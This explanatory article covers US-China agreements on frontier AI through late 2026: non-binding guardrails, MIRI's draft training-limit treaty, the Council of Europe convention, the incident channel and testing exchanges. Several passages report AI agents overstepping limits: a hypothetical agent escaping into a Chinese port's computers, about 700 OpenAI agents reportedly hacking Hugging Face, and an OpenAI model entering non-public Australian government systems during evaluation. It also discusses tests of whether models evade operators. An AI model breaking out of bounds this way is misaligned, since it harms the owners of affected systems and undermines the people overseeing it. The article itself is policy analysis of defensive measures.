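# International agreements on frontier AI: non-binding guardrails and binding limits on training

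## What the two kinds of agreement are

International agreements on frontier AI are arrangements between states about how companies and governments build, test and release the most capable AI models. The United States and China matter most because their companies build the most capable models. States that want to reduce the risks from these models have two broad options. They can adopt guardrails, which are shared understandings about safety practices and do not limit how capable a model may become. Or they can adopt a training limit, which forbids training any model with more than a stated amount of computation.

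A promise to warn the other side of a serious AI incident is a guardrail. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Under such a promise, Washington would tell Beijing what had happened, and Beijing would be less likely to mistake the intrusion for an attack. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest a similar arrangement, with regular talks between technical experts and perhaps a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent comes up.

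One example of a training limit is the ban on any training above 10^24 FLOP in a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had already used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, ten times the proposed ceiling, and the first of them was OpenAI's GPT-4. The ban would therefore stop companies from training GPT-4 again, as well as from building models larger than today's.

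### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is far from one now. In April 2026 Anthropic announced another, Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and decided not to release it to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander regard that announcement as the turning point that revived the idea of US-China talks on AI risk. As AI improves, an agreement about "frontier models" comes to cover different systems, while a limit in FLOP stays the same until somebody changes it.

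Training and use are separate activities, and an agreement can cover one without the other. A language model consists largely of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. When people later use the model, the parameters normally stay fixed. A training limit applies only to the first activity, so a company could comply with it fully and still serve an existing model to a billion people.

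Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For a language model, a standard approximation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

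6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or roughly six times what the 10^24 limit would allow. To comply, its developer could keep the size and cut the text to about 2.4 trillion tokens, or keep all the text and shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters. Either way the result would normally be a weaker model.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as a benchmark, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A thousand of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A thousand H100s are a serious investment, but a small cluster by the standards of the leading companies.

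The formula describes the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to make it more useful or better at reasoning, a stage known as post-training. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

### What makes an agreement binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". A pact, a protocol or an exchange of letters can therefore be a treaty if the states consent to be bound by it. Sometimes a signature is enough to express this consent, but many treaties also require ratification, a later act by which a state confirms its consent, usually after domestic approval.

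Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith and may not use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. If the United States had ratified a training limit and an American court then struck down the statute that implemented it, the United States would still be in breach. A weaker duty begins earlier. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, which contains these rules, but it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law. "Binding" describes what a state owes, and whether others can detect a breach or respond to it depends on what else the treaty contains.

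States also make agreements that they do not intend to be law, which diplomats often call political commitments. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on them. Fife, as chair of the drafting committee, presented the first five draft conclusions in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2026). The committee's definition covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law.

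Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause stating that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question, but other provisions can contradict it, and the committee wants lawyers to consider all the indications together. The title matters little. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice found that a document called a memorandum of understanding was a treaty. A non-binding text can still have legal effects. Fife notes that it may bind a participant under that state's domestic law, and some members of the committee pointed out that it can help show how states understand an existing treaty.

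Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a political commitment on AI in 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress how little the two governments bargained over, and propose the commitment as a model for whatever comes out of the current talks. Each government had its own reasons for the policy, neither made its restraint conditional on the other's, and they negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. The model works only where both governments already want to do what they agree to.

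### Two questions, four combinations

International agreements on frontier AI can differ in whether they are legally binding and in whether they govern safety practices or the scale of training. Debates usually contrast non-binding guardrails with a binding limit on training, but other combinations are possible. States could write a duty to warn of incidents into a treaty, as they did for nuclear accidents in a convention adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl. They could also announce a limit on training as a non-binding political pledge.

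| | Governs safety practices | Governs the scale of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Not binding** | US-China understandings of 2026 | Voluntary pacing among AI companies |
| **Binding** | Council of Europe AI convention (not yet in force) | Proposals only, such as MIRI's draft treaty |

The US-China understandings of 2026, which began with an agreement in May to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, are political commitments about practices. Under voluntary pacing, companies agree among themselves to hold back the growth of their models. It is in the non-binding row only because no other row fits better. The International Law Commission's committee deliberately excluded private entities from its definition, so a pact between companies does not count even as a non-binding international agreement.

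The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The convention shows that states will accept binding commitments on AI, although they could accept this one because of its particular terms.

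The full text, which the European Commission reproduced in *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), obliges parties to see that AI systems respect human rights and democratic processes. They must have measures for assessing and reducing risks, which include, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain. Each party must also consider whether to ban certain uses of AI altogether. Nothing in the text limits how large a model anyone may train, and the exemptions take most of frontier development out of its reach:

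- National defence falls outside the convention entirely.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
- It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A training run of any size would normally fall under the last of these. Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply them directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would rely on its existing AI Act.

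The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more, including all three from member states. It would then enter into force after at least three months. A final ratification in December 2026, for example, would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

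The United States signed the convention on the first day but has not ratified it. China has not signed and currently cannot, because signature is open only to member states, the EU and the outside countries that helped draft the text. It could join only after the convention is in force, by an invitation that requires the consent of every existing party. The only binding AI treaty on offer therefore creates almost no duties today for the two countries that build the strongest models, and it would not limit the size of their training runs even if both joined.

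Binding limits on training have been proposed, but no state has adopted one. MIRI's draft agreement is a detailed proposal with fifteen articles.

### The risks each kind addresses

Guardrails mainly address harm from models that already exist or soon will. MacCarthy and Schonander would start the US-China talks with three kinds of model: those that help people mount cyberattacks, those that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and unreliable ones whose mistakes could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim of the May agreement more narrowly, as keeping such models away from non-state actors, meaning people and groups outside any government's authority. An incident warning also gives some protection against one government mistaking an accident for an attack.

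A training limit addresses a more distant danger. Its advocates expect that nobody could control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. MIRI holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods, and the stated purpose of its draft treaty is to reduce the risk of human extinction. The draft is also meant to prevent a war, since a state that believed a rival was close to superintelligence might attack first.

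The two kinds of agreement address different risks. Under non-binding guardrails, two governments could test every model, keep criminals from using any of them and warn each other of every accident, while their companies still built the uncontrollable superintelligence that MIRI fears. A ban on large training runs would leave existing models in circulation, including any that can help with a cyberattack. How much a state should give up for a training limit therefore depends heavily on how likely it thinks uncontrollable superintelligence is, and experts disagree deeply about that.

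MIRI also disagrees with MacCarthy and Schonander about whether guardrails should lead to a binding treaty. MIRI sketches a gradual route to its treaty that starts with joint commitments on the misuse of AI, moves to secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs, and ends with limits that each side can check. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend similar first steps but do not want the parties to aim for a binding treaty. They allow that red lines might enter the talks one day, once the two sides trust each other more. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would suit both plans, so a government's support for a hotline reveals little about whether it would ever accept a limit on training.

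## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China have made a few political commitments on AI since 2024. After a meeting, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, and officials often add more in interviews, so accounts of what was agreed can differ. Both governments have confirmed agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that the two sides will hold a dialogue on AI, and that they will set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials have described several other points of agreement that do not appear in China's accounts of the same meetings.

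### November 2024: nuclear weapons

Officials from the two countries held talks on AI risk in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay in human hands. A newsletter article from May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the earlier talks with producing this pledge. The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk for about two years.

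The pledge is narrow and therefore fairly clear. A country would break it by building a system that could launch a nuclear weapon on its own authority. The pledge leaves much else open, including how far a human can rely on AI when deciding whether to launch. For example, an AI system might analyse satellite data, report an incoming attack and recommend a strike, and a president with ten minutes to decide might approve it. The country would arguably have kept its pledge because a human made the decision, even though everything the president knew about the attack came from the AI system.

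Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the United States and China to agree on red lines for its use there, and to bring other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, into the 2024 consensus.

### May 2026: a dialogue or a protocol

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no agenda.

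Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC during the summit that the two sides would set up a protocol for best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

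A protocol would be a set of agreed practices, whereas a dialogue is a series of meetings. China confirmed the meetings but not the subject Bessent gave for them. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a broader agenda by calling for a "race to the top" on safety and urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent told CNBC that the arrangement would contain "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and that the United States would then "roll those out to the world". The day the interview appeared, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warned that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Cai, who does not speak for her government, supports exchanges on testing methods and incident reports, so her objection concerns who would write the rules.

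Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the summit.

### September 2026: the dialogue and the incident channel

The September talks took place at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads on economic relations with the United States. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and he presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, a subject Beijing had long wanted to reopen.

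China did not respond to the proposal at first. Its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, confirmed only that AI had been discussed. The state news agency Xinhua listed AI alongside trade and investment, and China Daily put it in the headline of *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Four days later, the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and He had led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the same briefing. "First" must refer to the format, since the two governments had already discussed AI risk in 2024. A drawback of this format is that the officials responsible for discussing AI were also bargaining over tariffs at the same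 meeting. The regular exchanges between technical experts that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend would need other participants.

On the morning of 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump seemed to rule out anything new on AI. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said, and added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks that day make the claim about China doubtful, because he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

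The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue and an incident channel when the visit ended. The American version is in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which came out late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost word for word:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
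|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Its purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

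This is the best-documented understanding of the year, because each government published the same commitments in its own name. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported them. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they count the Manhattan meeting as the first.

The most obvious difference between the two governments' statements is the name. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants to replace it. The title therefore does not show that the two governments plan to discuss systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to use the new term. China's own statement does not use it.

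A dialogue with this purpose commits governments to little, because they can exchange views on risks for years without changing how anyone tests or releases a model.

The incident channel is more concrete, but neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Bessent's original proposal set the threshold at a national security event, but neither September text includes it. In mid-November the public statements still did not establish who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company's AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese port, officials in Washington would have no published guidance from either government on whether to report it, how quickly,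 or to whom.

The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. The armed forces could use a military line to warn each other about a malfunctioning AI weapon, but the memorandum is a separate commitment from the AI channel.

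### November 2026: the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a speech in New York nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" that companies had not yet released, and ways of keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

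No Chinese official appears to have confirmed that plan. The Chinese readout of He Lifeng's video call with Bessent and Greer on 6 November, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), did not mention AI.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He admitted that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. But he named no practice for the guardrails to cover, and until the two governments choose one, neither can comply with or violate the agreement.

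The official Chinese account, Xinhua's Chinese-language report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), mentions no agreement on guardrails. According to the report, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so Xi's phrase could cover anything from an unreliable model to a terrorist's cyberattack.

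In the same account, Xinhua paraphrased Trump in a single clause, in which he proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It used that American term for Trump's remarks but the ordinary Chinese word for AI when it paraphrased Xi.

According to the Chinese side, the two countries jointly decided on an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that also appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Such a plan might eventually include AI, but the Chinese-language account does not connect the two.

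The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He ranked the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

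This rule, if China accepts it, goes well beyond the 2024 pledge, which concerns only nuclear weapons. However, Bessent gave more than one version of it. The sentence above covers any military decision that an AI system makes, but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks and attacks a target by itself during a border skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second, since a human officer could have ordered the operation that morning. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since it covers a person who presses a button whenever a machine recommends it.

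Yang and Wang do not mention military AI in their account. Xi's statement that AI should always stay under human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and Beijing may have chosen not to publish that part of the conversation. For now, though, one American official is the only source for the military understanding, which makes it much less certain than the nuclear pledge.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

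It is unclear whether the two governments held the round of dialogue they had promised for November. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the American side may count the presidents' conversation as that round. But neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's later remarks mentions a session of the dialogue.

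As of 5 December, there appears to be no public record of a date, participants or a result for a separate round of talks. Officials may have met privately, but there is no known text from such a meeting on testing, non-state actors or what counts as an incident. Both governments agreed to establish the incident channel, but neither appears to have announced that it is working.

The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

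### What the two presidents want

Trump's main concern is keeping the United States ahead, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails for that reason. In Shenzhen, on the same day he spoke of minimum guardrails, he said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) summarised his position as a warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

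These statements are less contradictory than they look, because a government can promise to warn a rival about accidents without regulating any company. Trump accepted an incident channel the day after he ruled out new guardrails. But his statements leave very little room for a binding agreement, and even less for one that limits training.

Xi has been more consistent but less specific. In Washington and again in Shenzhen, he called for AI to remain under human control, and in Shenzhen he also asked for closer coordination on its risks. Almost nobody opposes human control of AI, but he proposed no method of achieving it in the published accounts. He could mean pre-release tests, rules for weapons or a limit on how capable models may become. Nothing in those accounts suggests that either president proposed a limit on training.

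The two governments also differ on how to involve other countries. In September, a reporter asked whether the US-China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, though he also called the talks with Washington an important pathway (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Bessent's plan in May was for the United States to put its own practices and values into the arrangement and then take them to the rest of the world.

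## Which topics guardrails cover and how they work

Proposals for US-China guardrails mostly cover six topics: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, failures in critical infrastructure, loss of human control, military use and incident warning. The two governments have published matching statements on only two of them. The 2024 nuclear pledge covers a small part of military use, and the September 2026 understanding covers incident warning. On the other four, the nearest official text is usually one that a single government wrote for its own companies and agencies.

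The main American text is an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. It creates a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models", mainly by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. China has the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which its national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies behind the talks, the framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks.

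| Topic | Agreed by both governments | Nearest text or practice on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack capability | Nothing specific | US executive order; China's Framework 2.0 |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Nothing specific | China's Framework 2.0; classified US tests |
| Failures in critical infrastructure | Nothing specific | US executive order, on software flaws |
| Loss of human control | Nothing specific | China's Framework 2.0 |
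| Military use | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Incident warning | A channel, with no definition of an incident | Bessent's speech of November 2026 |

### What a shared practice would involve

The basic guardrail against cyberattacks is a test before release. A developer gives the model real software, measures how many unknown flaws it finds and whether it can turn them into working attacks, and then decides who may use it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that the governments also name categories of critical infrastructure to protect, perhaps hospitals and power grids, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities they consider unacceptable. Such lists are harder to agree on because they could restrain the governments themselves as well as criminals.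 The US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps to assess American models, also has an offensive cyber mission, and Chinese operations against American infrastructure have made the subject especially sensitive in Washington.

Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants them to spread. Guardrails for these weapons combine a test of whether a model gives real help to someone building one with a filter that blocks such help. The United States already has both for nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also built classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests. Other developers are learning the method through an industry body,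 the Frontier Model Forum, which shows that a safeguard can spread even when the tests behind it stay secret.

China's account of the September summit mentions both topics only in general terms. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

AI can cause failures in critical infrastructure even without an attacker. If an AI system that advises power grid operators misreads a fault, the operators may disconnect the wrong line and black out a city. Xiao proposes that the two countries work towards common expectations for testing before deployment, common risk categories and a joint technical group that meets regularly. A reliability test reveals much less than a test of weapons knowledge, so the countries should be able to discuss this topic with relatively little risk.

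Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. The practices for this risk are testing whether a model tries to evade its operators and running those tests in secure environments. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Xiao adds that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident.

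Both governments endorse human control in principle, but that gives engineers no guidance on how to build a secure test environment. Asia Society expects the talks to address loss of control only in the most optimistic scenario, so guardrails are least developed for the risk that most worries advocates of a training limit.

For military use, a practical rule would specify who must approve an action, what that person must know and how much time they need. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, wrote that the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen includes unspecified "other safeguards". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump ordered it in June to update within 90 days. The two armed forces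 could begin by explaining their approval rules to each other.

### Exchanging testing methods

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". As with the nuclear pledge, each country acts for its own reasons, but here the two also share methods that help. For a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, an exchange might run like this:

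1. Experts from both sides define the risk in the same terms, for example as help that a biology student could not get from a search engine.
2. Each side explains what kinds of task it sets, how hard it tries to get round the model's refusals, and who marks the answers.
3. Each side builds its own version of the test and runs it on its own country's models.
4. At the next meeting, the experts compare problems they met and safeguards that worked.

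Neither side hands over a model or has to reveal its scores. The detailed tasks and their answers would stay secret, as would any unpatched software flaws. The US executive order keeps even the threshold for dangerous cyber capability classified, because publishing it could reveal something about US cyber operations.

The secrecy is necessary because, as Sheehan warns, learning to test for a capability can be close to learning to build it. To write a good virus test, biologists have to break the work into steps, find the steps where amateurs fail and write down the right answers. Anyone who obtains the whole test has a rough guide to the hard parts. An AI developer could also train a model on the tasks until its score rises. This is easiest when a computer does the marking, so a test that automatically checks whether a cyberattack succeeded can also be used to train a model to carry out cyberattacks.

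Sheehan would share a technique when it adds much more safety than capability. If one made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure safety on such a scale. But if "25 per cent safer" means that the chance of a disaster falls by a quarter, and the effects multiply, ten such techniques would remove about 94 per cent of the risk and make the rival's models about 22 per cent more capable. An official who mainly fears accidents would accept that trade, but one who mainly fears a Chinese lead in military AI might refuse it, and no safety test can settle whose priorities are right.

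If a technical exchange looks too risky, the experts can discuss their general approach to testing instead. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan also expects cooperation to start with limited information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

China can contribute too, because it has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models, while American researchers have more experience with the technical side of frontier safety. Sheehan also expects the conversations to show each side how well the other understands a risk, because officials who have never seriously tested for it will struggle to discuss the details. Even if a government does understand the risk, it may not act on it.

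### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments address what a developer should do when a test goes badly, which an exchange of methods leaves open. Sixteen companies made the commitments in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and four more companies joined later.

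Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it planned to keep its models below them. Each company would publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, to let outsiders test their systems for weaknesses, and to report publicly on their progress except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

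In the most far-reaching promise, a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This limit on development is voluntary and conditional. Suppose a company's threshold is a model that can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. If its new model can do this but a filter reliably blocks the help, the company may release the model and train a larger one. If no safeguard works, it has to stop, however little computing power it has used. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, would apply to every training run over that limit and to none below it, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

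The Seoul approach is weak because each company sets its own threshold, chooses the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments can advise, but the commitments give them no means of enforcement. The approach also depends on good tests, because a company that cannot measure loss of control well will not know when it has crossed that threshold.

### How an incident channel would work

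The US-China warning channel depends on domestic reporting rules, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that a company has not reported. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese port, for example, the company or the port would probably notice first. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that California has some reporting rules in a law called SB 53, which covers four categories of risk, and has coordinated with New York on what counts as an AI incident. Lim and Kok point out that the US proposal for the channel does not involve the private sector.

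An official then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Bessent's proposed threshold, a threat to national security, is hard to apply to real cases. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records, EconoTimes reported. If the service had been Chinese, an American official might have seen no threat to national security and made no call, while Chinese investigators who found the intrusion might have suspected espionage. A lower threshold would catch such cases, but each government would regularly have to tell its main rival about the security failures of its best companies. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that incident classifications, contact points and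 emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

In the warning, Washington would say which AI system was involved, which networks it had reached and whether it was still running. It would also say that nobody in the American government had ordered the intrusion. This denial is the most important part of the message and the hardest to believe, since a government behind a deliberate attack would claim the same. Technical details could make it more credible. If Washington told the port's engineers exactly how to shut the agent out, Beijing would have some reason to think Washington wanted the intrusion to end.

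Beijing would then confirm that it had received the warning, isolate the affected computers and hold off on retaliating while its experts checked the account. Neither side has publicly committed to doing this. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

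Staffing matters because earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Whoever answers an AI warning needs to understand it and be able to reach the country's leaders quickly. Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later.

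It is also unclear whose incidents the channel covers. Bessent described it as a way for either nation to alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That wording fits the port example, but it fits less well if a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, because the Chinese government may not know about the attack until the US government reports it.

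### Who could carry out an agreement

Testing exchanges and incident warnings both need people who understand frontier models and can commit their government. Neither government has a single body with both the knowledge and the authority, a problem Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The executive order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge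 of the new access process and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Bessent leads the talks with China, but he has a small staff, and the Treasury has not traditionally worked on AI.

China has more power to stop a model's release but less capacity to assess its risks. Companies must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires security assessments, but no Chinese agency specialises in evaluating frontier risks. Much of the expertise is in research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does not test models itself. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but cannot direct the regulators, the security services or the armed forces.

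Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to have every frontier model tested for help with biological weapons before release. CAISI could design the American test but could not make companies submit their models for it. China's Cyberspace Administration could probably hold back a model that failed, but would need someone else to design the test and interpret the results. The US government can stop a model, as it showed in June 2026 when an export control order led Anthropic to withdraw one, but that was a single emergency measure, and a testing agreement would need a routine procedure.

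The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, ran into the same problem, although accounts differ on what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander describe American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society blames the channel's collapse on generalists on both sides, none of whom came from an institution with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Both analyses recommend combining senior officials with experts. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years.

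### What advocates keep off the table

Advocates of guardrails generally want to keep export controls, open-weight policy and access to American models out of the talks, because each would turn a technical exchange into a negotiation.

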